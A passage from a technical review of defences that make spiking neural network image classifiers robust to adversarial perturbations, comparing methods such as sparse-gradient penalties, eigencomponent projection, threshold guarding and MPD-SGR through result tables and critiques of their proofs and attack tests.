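| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 73.3% → 70.9% | 5.3% → 25.9% | 0.0% → 10.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16 | 75.3% → 69.3% | 7.6% → 28.1% | 0.0% → 11.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the adversarial examples. A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11 tested each of the method's two parts alone.

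| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Weight penalty only | 91.1% | 26.6% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial examples only | 92.0% | 37.5% | 16.6% |
| Both | 90.7% | 45.2% | 21.2% |

The penalty alone doubled accuracy under the single-step attack but gave almost no protection against PGD. Adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by 4.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.3 points.

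These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Liu, Bu and colleagues (*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, 2024) retrained the CIFAR-10 VGG-11 network with RAT, and its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a fifty-step attack run with several surrogates. A network trained on five-step PGD examples without the weight penalty reached 14.6% under the same attack, but took 3.4 times as long per epoch to train. The two networks differ in both training attack and penalty, but the comparison suggests that stronger training examples can matter more than penalising the weights.

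### Why sparse gradients might help

Random noise harms SNNs much less than an adversarial attack does. On CIFAR-10, an undefended WRN-16 had 67.5% accuracy with random noise of up to 0.1 (about 25/255) added to every value, but only 5.2% under an FGSM attack at 8/255. Liu and colleagues, who ran these tests, set out to narrow this gap.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the image. For a small change $\epsilon\delta$, the probability moves by about $\epsilon\, g\cdot\delta$. If every $\delta_i$ is random and uniform between −1 and 1, its mean square is 1/3, so the mean squared change in $p$ is $\epsilon^2\|g\|_2^2/3$. The sign rule of FGSM moves $p$ by about $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, for a squared change of $\epsilon^2\|g\|_1^2$. The ratio of adversarial to random vulnerability is therefore

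$$3\,\frac{\|g\|_1^2}{\|g\|_2^2}, \qquad\text{which lies between } 3 \text{ and } 3\,\|g\|_0 .$$

The ratio is at most three times the number of non-zero entries in the gradient, $\|g\|_0$. With a gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0), the ratio is 3, and with (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 12. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had equal gradients, the ratio would be 9,216, and the attacker could move the probability 96 times as far as typical random noise does.

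However, a network with a small ratio isn't necessarily robust. The gradient (10, 0, 0, 0) also has the lowest possible ratio, but it lets an attacker move the probability by $10\epsilon$, compared with $4\epsilon$ for (1, 1, 1, 1). The theorem limits the gap between random and adversarial damage, and a network can close this gap by becoming more sensitive to random noise.

The proof also treats the surrogate gradient as the slope of a smooth function, although the real output is piecewise constant. For the example neuron at brightness 0.6 and changes of up to 7/255, both vulnerabilities are zero, so their ratio is undefined. The approximation may be reasonable for larger changes in a large network with many thresholds. The theorem motivates the penalty, but it doesn't establish that the approximation holds in that case or guarantee robustness.

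### The gradient penalty and its cost

Training can't easily minimise a count of non-zero entries, so Liu and colleagues penalise the sum of absolute values, $\|g\|_1$, instead. Doing this directly would require differentiating the surrogate gradient a second time, and they found that SNNs failed to train that way. They estimate the sum by taking a small step and measuring how much the output changes:

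$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\left|\frac{p(x+h\,d)-p(x)}{h}\right|, \qquad d = \mathrm{sign}(g),\quad h = 0.01.$$

Here, $p$ compares only the correct class with the incorrect class that has the most output spikes. If the correct class leads by $m$ spikes, then $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. If the small step raises the lead from one spike to two, the probability rises from 0.731 to 0.881, the quotient is 15, and the penalty is 0.03 with $\lambda = 0.002$. If the lead rises from six spikes to seven, the quotient is only 0.16. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by responding less to the step or by giving the correct class a larger lead.

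The penalty used in training is arguably better than the theorem behind it, because $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ approximates the damage an attacker can do, while the theorem concerns only a ratio. The penalty shrinks large gradients as well as removing small ones. Liu and colleagues found that both the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of the gradient fell as $\lambda$ grew, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of sparser gradients from the benefit of smaller ones.

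They distinguish the method from adversarial training because the step is only used to estimate a slope and should be small. In practice the two are similar. A step of 0.01, about 2.6/255, is larger than the 2/255 limit of their own training attacks and follows the same sign rule as FGSM. However, it moves the image towards the correct class instead of away from it, and the penalty encourages a stable output rather than the correct output that adversarial training aims for.

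The next table shows results for VGG-11 and WRN-16. CIFAR10-DVS is an event-camera version of CIFAR-10. PGD runs for fifty steps, while Auto-PGD runs for ten and adjusts its step size automatically.

| Data and network | Training | No attack | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16 | Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Gradient penalty | 86.6% | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| | Adversarial | 91.0% | 14.6% | 9.1% |
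| | Both | 85.6% | 36.7% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | Adversarial | 90.0% | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| | Both | 85.9% | 27.7% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16 | Adversarial | 67.4% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| | Both | 60.4% | 18.1% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, VGG-11 | Ordinary | 78.8% | 4.4% | – |
| | Gradient penalty | 77.4% | 27.9% | – |
| | Adversarial | 76.8% | 51.6% | – |
| | Both | 75.6% | 61.2% | – |

Adding the penalty to adversarial training more than doubled accuracy under PGD in both WRN-16 experiments. It also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 5.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.0 on CIFAR-100, which Liu and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. The penalty also slows training. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, an epoch took 65 seconds with ordinary training, 193 with the gradient penalty, 459 with adversarial training and 583 with both.

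The CIFAR10-DVS result provides little evidence about changes in timing. Liu and colleagues sorted each recording into ten frames, and the attack made small real-valued changes to those frames. The test therefore doesn't cover events that an attacker adds, deletes or moves.

### Undefended networks with sparse gradients

In *Accuracy-Robustness Trade Off via Spiking Neural Network Gradient Sparsity Trail*, Luu (September 2025) reported that some SEW-ResNets with no defence score as well as published defences. SEW-ResNets are residual SNNs whose shortcuts combine the spikes entering a block with the spikes leaving it. Luu used the same attack settings as Ding and colleagues and compared the results with their published scores.

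| Data | Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-16 with RAT | 92.7% | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| | SEW-ResNet18, undefended | 73.8% | 47.0% | 34.3% |
| | SEW-ResNet50, undefended | 73.3% | 51.1% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-16 with RAT | 69.3% | 28.1% | 11.3% |
| | SEW-ResNet18, undefended | 42.2% | 20.8% | 13.5% |
| | SEW-ResNet50, undefended | 38.9% | 21.3% | 16.0% |

The undefended networks do better under PGD but are less accurate on unaltered images, by 19 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 30 on CIFAR-100. An older residual design, Spiking-ResNet34, lacks this robustness, with only 1.6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100.

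Luu attributes the scores to gradients that are already sparse. Some of the zero gradients come from the architecture. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each window, so with 2-by-2 windows it sends no gradient to three of the four inputs. Other zero gradients come from the spiking neurons. When Luu changed the networks to make their gradients denser, accuracy on unaltered images rose and accuracy under attack fell.

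The chain rule plausibly explains this trade-off. The input gradient and the gradient for the first layer's weights share most of their factors, so a zero in the shared part blocks both. This deprives the attacker of information but also prevents the early layers from learning. Luu also gives a formula meant to limit the number of non-zero weight gradients in terms of the number of non-zero input gradients. But the proof divides one upper bound by another, which doesn't give a bound on the ratio.

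Encoding also complicates the comparison with RAT. Luu used phase coding, which represents each pixel's brightness as a series of weighted spikes, much like the digits of a binary number. This adds another step without a useful derivative. The networks therefore differ in both encoding and architecture, and either difference could weaken a gradient attack.

### Whether sparsity hides the attacker's direction

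FGSM and PGD don't change a pixel whose gradient is zero, even though a large enough change might push a neuron over its threshold. In an SNN, the gradient can be zero because the pixel doesn't matter or because the surrogate gradient doesn't capture its influence. In the second case, a sparse gradient might protect the network only against attackers who rely on that surrogate.

Research on attacks gives this objection some support. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogates and found that the choice greatly affects how often an attack succeeds. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a surrogate that adapts to the membrane potential specifically to deal with "invisible" gradients.

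Liu and colleagues tested for hidden gradients with an ensemble attack from *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2023). The ensemble counts an image as broken if an attack with any of several surrogate gradients succeeds. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, the network trained with both adversarial training and the penalty had 33.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD using only the training surrogate. Its accuracy fell to 30.5% under an ensemble of four ways of computing the gradient, and to 27.1% under an ensemble of thirty widths of one surrogate. The network with adversarial training alone fell from 21.3% to 18.2% and 16.2%, respectively. The original scores were too high, but the penalty still improved accuracy by about 11 to 12 percentage points.

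The best evidence that the penalty does more than hide the gradient comes from random noise, which doesn't use a gradient. Under noise of up to 0.1, the gradient penalty alone raised WRN-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.5% to 86.3%, almost the same as its accuracy on unaltered images, so the network's output must have become more stable in typical directions. Random noise rarely points in the worst direction, though. After training with both methods, the same architecture's accuracy fell from 39.2% under ten-step PGD to 29.0% under ten-step Auto-PGD, so the simpler attack had missed many failures. Results from later attacks that adapt the surrogate to each input suggest that even ensemble tests can overstate robustness.

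The evidence that the undefended SEW-ResNets are robust is weaker. Luu checked that their gradients had a measurable size, but a measurable gradient may not point in a harmful direction. Luu also suspects that hidden gradients affected the benchmark, and calls for stronger attacks on networks with extremely sparse gradients because conventional gradient attacks "become ineffective" there. The high PGD scores may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to robust networks.

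### Removing the largest part of each weight update

Dominant eigencomponent projection (DEP) changes the gradient that updates the weights, not the gradient that an attacker follows. Zhang, Hu and Min (2025), in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, arrange the weight gradient as a matrix $G$ and split it into singular components, ordered by size. They then subtract the largest component and use the rest:

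$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad G - \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top .$$

The method has no strength setting to tune. If the singular values of a gradient are 3, 1 and 0.5, it removes the component with the largest value, which accounts for 88% of the gradient's squared length. The remainder still points downhill on the loss but excludes the direction that would otherwise dominate the update.

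Zhang and colleagues developed DEP after finding that one batch of FGSM examples per epoch could make the training of an otherwise ordinary SNN collapse. They argue that the repeated input of direct encoding concentrates the gradients in one direction, so the loss becomes sharply curved. Their proof that DEP avoids this direction assumes that the largest component of the gradient coincides with the direction of greatest curvature. The two may not coincide, because the gradient contains first derivatives and curvature depends on second derivatives. In their measurements on unaltered images, the greatest curvature fell by 13% to 37%, depending on the data set. They measured curvature with respect to the weights, which is only indirectly connected to changes in the input.

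The accuracy gains are nevertheless large. The networks ran for four time steps, and the attack was seven-step PGD. The arrows show the effect of adding DEP to ordinary training and to adversarial training.

| Data and network | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, PGD | Adversarial, no attack | Adversarial, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 93.8% → 90.2% | 0.0% → 31.4% | 91.2% → 86.6% | 14.1% → 44.4% |
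| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 72.4% → 70.3% | 0.2% → 8.1% | 69.7% → 64.2% | 8.5% → 27.1% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-16 | 56.8% → 54.5% | 0.1% → 12.0% | 49.9% → 46.3% | 3.0% → 18.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 57.8% → 53.5% | 0.0% → 4.3% | 51.0% → 49.8% | 6.4% → 9.1% |

DEP only partly solved the problem of mixed batches. With one batch of FGSM examples per epoch, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.2% to 40.6%. With five, it fell to 12.1%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

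Zhang and colleagues also used a five-point checklist to test for hidden gradients. PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM, white-box attacks more than black-box attacks, and larger perturbation limits more than smaller ones, with accuracy reaching zero as the limit grew. Increasing PGD from 7 to 80 steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 31.4% to 25.4%, and from 44.4% to 39.8% with adversarial training. Accuracy barely changed over the last thirty steps.

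The fifth point is whether random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Zhang and colleagues respond that FGSM and PGD still fool the network, but that doesn't test random sampling. None of the five points involves varying the surrogate. A long attack can settle at a stable score because it has found nearly every failure or because the surrogate keeps leading it to the same place. The scores are therefore harder to trust than those from an ensemble attack, and the two kinds shouldn't be ranked against each other.

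### Sparse weights instead of sparse gradients

Sparse connections also don't guarantee sparse gradients, since each pixel may still affect the output through some path. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, remove connections mainly to save memory and energy. They train a conventional network on adversarial examples, remove the connections that matter least for robustness, copy the remaining weights into an SNN and continue adversarial training there.

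For CIFAR-10 and VGG-16, they tested the results with an ensemble of nineteen ways to compute the gradient, each with ten-step PGD.

| Network | Connections removed | No attack | Ensemble PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted | 0% | 92.0% | 27.9% |
| Converted | 70% | 90.9% | 28.2% |
| Converted | 90% | 89.5% | 26.1% |
| Converted, uneven removal across layers | 99% | 85.2% | 22.9% |
| Trained as an SNN from the start | 90% | 87.4% | 11.9% |

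Robustness depended heavily on starting from a robust conventional network, but changed little when up to 90% of the connections were removed. The whole procedure took 24.5 hours, compared with 40.6 for training a sparse SNN from the start. Schmolli and colleagues also tried adding the penalties from RAT and sparse-gradient training to the SNN they trained from the start. With 90% of the connections missing, training became unstable and sensitive to its settings, and they couldn't make either work.

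Their tests also show how much an attack using a single surrogate can miss. Under FGSM, the converted network with 90% of its connections removed scored 54.8% when the attack used the training surrogate, but 41.1% against the full ensemble. They then ran Square Attack, which searches for harmful changes using only the network's outputs. It left the network with 36.3% accuracy after 5,000 queries per image, whereas the strongest gradient attack left it with 21.1%, as one would expect if the network's gradients still point towards harmful changes.

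## Training experiments that regulate the membrane potential

In a network with hidden spiking layers, a small change to an image can alter the output only if it makes some neuron fire when it would otherwise stay silent, or the reverse. This depends on how far the neuron's membrane potential is from the threshold. Penalties on weights and gradients affect that distance only indirectly, so several groups have tried to regulate the potential itself.

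In a simple example, two neurons have a threshold of 1 and a leak factor of 0.5. Neuron A has a potential of 0.99, and neuron B has a potential of 0.70. An altered image raises both potentials by 0.02 at the first step. At the second step, both neurons receive an undisturbed input of 0.6.

| Neuron | Potential at step 1 | Carried to step 2 | Potential at step 2 | Output spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
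| A, original | 0.99 | 0.495 | 1.095 (fires) | 0 1 |
| A, disturbed | 1.01 (fires) | 0 | 0.60 | 1 0 |
| B, original | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0 0 |
| B, disturbed | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0 0 |

The disturbance makes A fire one step early, which resets its potential. At step 2, A's potential is therefore off by 0.495, about 25 times the original disturbance, while B's is off by only 0.01. The next layer receives two changed spike values from A and none from B.

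*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* expresses the risk as a probability. If the disturbance is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a neuron at distance $d$ from its threshold flips with probability $1 - \Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, neuron A flips 46% of the time and neuron B about 0.1% of the time.

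The distance to the threshold also affects the attacker's gradient. A common surrogate gradient is the triangle $\max(0,\, 1 - |u - \theta|)$, which equals 0.99 for A, 0.70 for B and zero for any potential below 0 or above 2. Moving potentials away from the threshold can therefore raise accuracy under attack by preventing flips or by weakening the gradient that guides the attack. The second effect offers little protection, because an attacker can use a different surrogate, as in the *Attacking the Spike* experiments.

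As with sparse gradients, telling these effects apart requires attacks that use other gradients or tests with random noise. The accuracies below are again measured over the whole test set, with direct encoding and an attack limit of 8/255 unless otherwise stated.

### How a disturbance evolves

Ding, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks*, track the difference $e[t]$ between a neuron's potential on the original image and on the altered one. If $\Delta s_j[t]$ is the difference in the spikes arriving from neuron $j$, then until the neuron first fires on either image,

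$$e[t] = \alpha\, e[t-1] + \sum_j w_j\, \Delta s_j[t].$$

After a spike, the exact equation has an extra term for the reset, $-\alpha\,(u[t-1]s[t-1] - \tilde u[t-1]\tilde s[t-1])$, where tildes mark values for the altered image. Ding and colleagues drop this term because it makes the difference in potential, $e[t]$, jump up and down. Without it, the difference is smooth and grows with the size of the disturbance. A constant disturbance $J$ gives $e[t] = J(1-\alpha^t)/(1-\alpha)$. Their networks keep 99% of the potential at each step ($\alpha = 0.99$), so the difference reaches 7.7$J$ after eight steps. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would stay below 2$J$.

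However, the dropped term distinguishes neuron A from neuron B. The simplified equation gives both neurons a difference of 0.01 at step 2, although A's true difference is 0.495. The equation still accounts for flips in earlier layers, since they change the incoming spikes. It omits only the effect of a neuron's own flip on its later potential.

For the simplified equation, Ding and colleagues state a limit on the disturbance of a whole layer over all time steps:

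$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|e[t]\|_2^2} \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}\, \sqrt{\sum_t \|\Delta s[t]\|_2^2},$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of the layer's weights. Control engineers call this property input-output stability, because an input disturbance of limited size can't cause an unlimited response.

The printed constant is too small in general. Suppose a neuron has one input of weight 1, a leak factor of 0.5, and an incoming spike train that differs by 1 at each of three steps. Its potential then differs by 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the left side of the inequality is 2.51 and the right side is 2.45. The proof omits the cross terms when squaring a sum. Replacing $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ with $1-\alpha$ makes the limit correct. The mistake does not matter for the paper's own networks, where the true factor over eight steps is at most 7.7 and the printed formula gives 10.

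Even the corrected theorem doesn't prove robustness, because it limits how far the potentials move but not how many neurons then fire differently. A disturbance of 0.02 was enough to flip neuron A. Without a limit on flips, the result for one layer can't be extended to the next. The same gap is why the theorem behind RAT needs a very large constant.

### Penalising the disturbance

During training, the network processes each image and an adversarial version of it. Ding and colleagues take the difference between the two inputs to the last spiking layer, put it through the simplified equation and add the sum of all squared values $e[t]^2$ to the loss. They also replace the ordinary neuron with a "dynamic LIF" (DLIF) neuron, in which a trainable number multiplies the leak factor at each layer and time step. After training, these numbers were all still close to 1.

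The next table shows the effect of adding the penalty to adversarial training. All networks use DLIF neurons and eight time steps, and were trained on single-step attacks of up to 4/255. The second column shows whether training also included the weight penalty from RAT. PGD runs for forty steps and Auto-PGD for ten.

| Data and network | RAT weight penalty | No attack | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
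| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | No | 90.1% → 87.2% | 28.0% → 36.4% | 23.1% → 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | Yes | 89.6% → 88.9% | 28.6% → 33.9% | 29.1% → 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16 | No | 90.2% → 90.1% | 31.0% → 33.4% | 27.9% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16 | Yes | 91.4% → 91.2% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 31.4% → 32.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | No | 63.4% → 63.9% | 15.3% → 15.5% | 13.6% → 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | Yes | 65.9% → 66.3% | 17.5% → 17.8% | 19.8% → 20.7% |
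| CIFAR-100, WRN-16 | No | 65.9% → 65.3% | 13.3% → 14.1% | 12.0% → 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16 | Yes | 66.6% → 65.6% | 13.4% → 14.4% | 14.9% → 15.9% |

The gain is large only for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. In the other six rows, accuracy under attack changed by −0.5 to +2.4 percentage points. The paper's discussion also overstates the method's robustness by quoting 49.0% and 56.7% as accuracies under seven-step PGD. In its table these are FGSM scores, and the same two networks scored 38.7% and 40.3% under seven-step PGD.

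The penalty works only when the network is trained on adversarial examples. When Ding and colleagues trained with random noise instead, accuracy under forty-step PGD stayed below 0.5% with or without the penalty. On VGG-5, a smaller network, the penalty raised accuracy under Auto-PGD from 22.4% to 23.9%, while penalising RAT's spike distance instead gave 22.1%. The DLIF neuron did little for robustness by itself, but it made training more stable. When Ding and colleagues doubled the penalty, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 64.6% with ordinary neurons but stayed at about 85% with DLIF neurons.

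All the white-box attacks computed gradients with the surrogate used in training, so the attacker couldn't choose a different one. Ding and colleagues measured smaller disturbances in the penalised networks, but a badly guided attack would also produce these. Hidden gradients are perhaps a less obvious explanation here than for methods that move potentials away from the threshold, since this penalty doesn't directly reward such movement. But the training examples are generated with the same surrogate, and a network can lower its penalty by making those examples less harmful.

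### Learning how fast a disturbance leaks away

With a leak factor of 0.99, a disturbance to the membrane potential barely decays before the neuron fires. *FEEL-SNN* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate leak factor for every neuron and time step. *HoSNNs* (2023) takes a related approach but adapts the firing thresholds.

Xu and colleagues start from the chain rule. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image multiplies leak factors, weights and surrogate derivatives together, so reducing any of them reduces the gradient. With a leak factor of 0.5, for example, a disturbance at the first of four steps shrinks to an eighth by the last. But this argument is about the surrogate gradient, and a smaller surrogate gradient can mean either that the network is more stable or only that the attacker has less information. The leak factors are also trained with the weights on the ordinary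 classification loss, which has no term that rewards small leak factors.

The other half of the method is frequency encoding. A Fourier transform splits the image into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), and the encoder removes more detail at each time step. With 32-by-32-pixel images and eight time steps, the first step keeps the whole image, and the last keeps only 25 of the 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel. The idea is that adversarial changes extend into the high frequencies, while most of the image's content is in the low ones. The filter is differentiable, and Xu and colleagues let their attacks compute gradients through it, so an attacker can also concentrate on the frequencies that get through.

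They also tried fixed leak factors. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for VGG-11 with four time steps, under a weaker limit of 4/255. PGD runs for four steps. CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses numerical optimisation to reduce the correct class's lead.

| Encoding and leak factor | No attack | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, ordinary network | 92.6% | 35.5% | 15.6% | 6.9% |
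| Frequency, 1 (no leak) | 92.3% | 39.7% | 21.6% | 10.1% |
| Frequency, 0.5 | 90.3% | 42.7% | 24.1% | 11.7% |
| Frequency, 0.3 | 89.3% | 52.2% | 38.0% | 12.4% |
| Frequency, 0 (no memory) | 81.8% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 12.5% |
| Frequency, learned | 92.7% | 44.3% | 30.3% | 12.4% |

The results for the network with no memory suggest that the rise in the PGD column comes from a failing attack, although Xu and colleagues take it as support for their theory. Four-step PGD normally does more damage than FGSM under the same limit, but on this network it did slightly less. CW reduced the network's accuracy to 12.5%, almost the same as for the networks with leak factors of 0.3 and 0.5. Part of that drop may come from larger changes to the image, because the printed CW formula penalises the size of the change without limiting each pixel.

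The evidence for the learned leak factors is more convincing. They preserved accuracy on unaltered images and helped against adversarial images made on a separately trained network, without using the defended network's gradient. Accuracy on such PGD images rose from 47.0% to 56.7%. This is only partial evidence, because the separate network may have resembled the ordinary network more closely than the defended one.

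The gains were small at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-11, the full method raised accuracy under seven-step PGD from 8.6% to 11.1% with adversarial training, and from 8.9% to 12.4% with RAT. Xu and colleagues did not vary the attack's surrogate.

### Moving potentials away from the threshold

Threshold guarding, the method introduced in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, penalises potentials for being close to the threshold. For a margin $m$, each potential adds

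$$\max(0,\; m - |u - \theta|)$$

to an average over neurons and time steps. With a margin of 0.5, neuron A would add 0.49, neuron B would add 0.20, and a neuron more than 0.5 from the threshold would add nothing. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training, because a strong penalty at the start kept the networks from converging.

Some neurons have to stay near the threshold for the network to classify well. The method adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.4 to their potential at every step, which turns them into noisy LIF neurons. They then fire with a probability that changes gradually with their potential. The disturbance of 0.02 that flipped neuron A now raises its chance of firing only from 49.4% to 50.6%.

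The noise makes neurons further from the threshold more sensitive to the disturbance, so it replaces a few large risks with many small ones. Neuron B, which the disturbance didn't affect before, now fires 32.9% of the time instead of 31.8%. The paper's formula implies this trade-off, since more noise reduces sensitivity only for potentials within one standard deviation of the threshold.

The paper also includes a theorem bounding how far the output can move. The theorem divides the possible images into regions where the spike pattern is fixed and treats the network as a linear function within each region, which is correct for ReLU networks. But once the image has passed through a spiking layer, the output depends only on the spikes, so it is constant within a region and the linear part is zero. The theorem would then imply that the output never changes, although crossing into another region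 can change the predicted class. It therefore can't explain the experimental results.

After threshold guarding, about 40% fewer membrane potentials were near the threshold. This confirms that the penalty works as designed, but it doesn't measure how many flips occur under attack. The ablation is more informative because it tests the margin penalty and the noise separately, on CIFAR-100 with VGG-11. "FGSM, random start" makes a small random change before the gradient step.

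| Training | Added | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, random start | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 71.4% | 5.9% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| | Margin penalty | 64.3% | 17.1% | 25.9% | 0.5% |
| | Noise | 70.6% | 8.1% | 31.7% | 0.1% |
| | Both | 66.9% | 21.5% | 39.1% | 0.5% |
| RAT | Nothing | 67.8% | 20.9% | 46.2% | 6.9% |
| | Margin penalty | 61.4% | 26.2% | 42.7% | 6.2% |
| | Noise | 68.1% | 25.2% | 50.1% | 9.1% |
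| | Both | 63.3% | 33.8% | 50.8% | 9.3% |

The margin penalty helped against plain FGSM, but adding it to RAT lowered accuracy under forty-step PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%. Almost all of the method's gain against PGD came from the noise. Adding the margin penalty to the noise raised accuracy under PGD by 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.8 points. If the penalty had mainly prevented flips, it should have helped against both attacks. The results fit better with a surrogate gradient that misleads a single-step attack but does less harm to a many-step one.

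The results for WRN-16 on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. With ordinary training, threshold guarding kept 51.4% accuracy under FGSM, 11.7% under seven-step PGD and 0.5% under forty-step PGD. Combined with RAT, it kept 54.6% after seven steps, 38.1% after twenty and 33.1% after forty. Accuracy was still falling at forty steps, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further.

Noise makes an attack harder to run because the gradient changes from one pass to the next. The standard remedy is to average it over several passes. The paper reports two tests that do this, each with three passes, which is few for noise this strong. With seven steps of Auto-PGD on CIFAR-100, adversarially trained WRN-16 networks scored 18.9% with threshold guarding and 14.5% with sparse-gradient training. After forty steps the scores were 7.5% and 7.2%, so threshold guarding had lost most of its advantage.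 None of the tests varied the surrogate.

### Moving potentials out of the surrogate's range

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, aim directly at the surrogate gradient. They treat the potentials in each channel of a layer as normally distributed, with a mean $\mu$ measured from the threshold and a standard deviation $\sigma$. If the surrogate is non-zero only within a distance $\gamma$ of the threshold, the share of potentials that pass on a gradient is

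$$\Omega = \Phi\big((\gamma-\mu)/\sigma\big) - \Phi\big((-\gamma-\mu)/\sigma\big).$$

The training loss includes the average of $\Omega$ over all layers, channels and time steps. The proof of the normal distribution assumes independent inputs at each step. This isn't true of a first layer that receives the same image at every step, but histograms from two deeper layers were close to normal.

Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 1 and $\gamma = 1$, so the range extends from 0 to 2. That is much wider than the zone in which a small disturbance can change whether a neuron fires, so a smaller $\Omega$ doesn't necessarily mean fewer fragile neurons. As an invented example, suppose the mean moves from 0.9 below the threshold to 1 below it, while the standard deviation grows from 0.3 to 1. Then $\Omega$ falls from 63% to 48%, but the share of potentials within 0.05 of the threshold rises from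 0.15% to 2.4%. Jiang and colleagues did find that their penalty lowered the mean and widened the distribution.

A method designed to shrink the surrogate gradient especially needs tests that don't rely on that gradient, and Jiang and colleagues provide some. One is an attack that replaces the surrogate with a gradient based on average firing rates, which doesn't vanish when membrane potentials leave the surrogate's range. The table shows results for VGG-11 with eight time steps and no adversarial training. Each arrow goes from the result with RAT's weight penalty to the result with MPD-SGR.

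| Data | Attack | Surrogate gradient | Rate-based gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 25.2% → 47.6% | 21.5% → 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 0.9% → 20.6% | 3.4% → 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 10.1% → 34.5% | 8.5% → 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 7 steps | 0.3% → 9.0% | 1.6% → 16.7% |

The improvement persists when the attack uses the rate-based gradient, so it can't come only from weakening the surrogate gradient used in training. But on CIFAR-100, switching the attack to the rate-based gradient cut MPD-SGR's accuracy under FGSM from 34.5% to 21.3%. Jiang and colleagues report the two attacks separately. The share of images classified correctly under both would be a better estimate of robustness, and it can't be higher than the lower of the two scores.

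They also tried three other surrogate functions, and MPD-SGR helped with each. Accuracy on unaltered images changed with the surrogate, so the networks must have been trained with it too. These tests therefore show that the method works with different training surrogates, but not that it withstands an attacker who can choose the surrogate. Like the checklist for DEP, the paper's checklist for hidden gradients has no item that involves changing the surrogate.

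### A comparison under matched conditions

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because small differences in training have large effects. Ding and colleagues reported 38.7% under seven-step PGD for their adversarially trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues reported 27.2% under the same attack for a network labelled DLIF, which they trained on weaker adversarial examples.

Jiang and colleagues compared several methods on VGG-11 with eight time steps. They used adversarial training with two-step PGD perturbations of up to 2/255 and tested every method against the same seven-step PGD attack.

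| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT | 91.4% | 23.0% | 69.4% | 9.2% |
| DLIF | 88.9% | 27.2% | 67.1% | 10.0% |
| Sparse gradients | 88.3% | 28.6% | 61.3% | 17.1% |
| FEEL-SNN | 89.0% | 29.5% | 68.1% | 12.1% |
| MPD-SGR | 90.7% | 33.4% | 69.6% | 22.2% |

MPD-SGR had the highest accuracy under attack on both data sets and lost little or no accuracy on unaltered images. Threshold guarding isn't in the table because its networks ran for four time steps. The threshold guarding paper includes DLIF in a comparison, but its DLIF figures match Ding and colleagues' runs at eight time steps without the disturbance penalty.

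A test with random noise suggests that these differences aren't only due to the attack. Jiang and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.1 (about 25/255) to CIFAR-100 images and tested networks trained without adversarial training.

| Method | No attack | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT weight penalty only | 72.8% | 49.9% | 0.3% |
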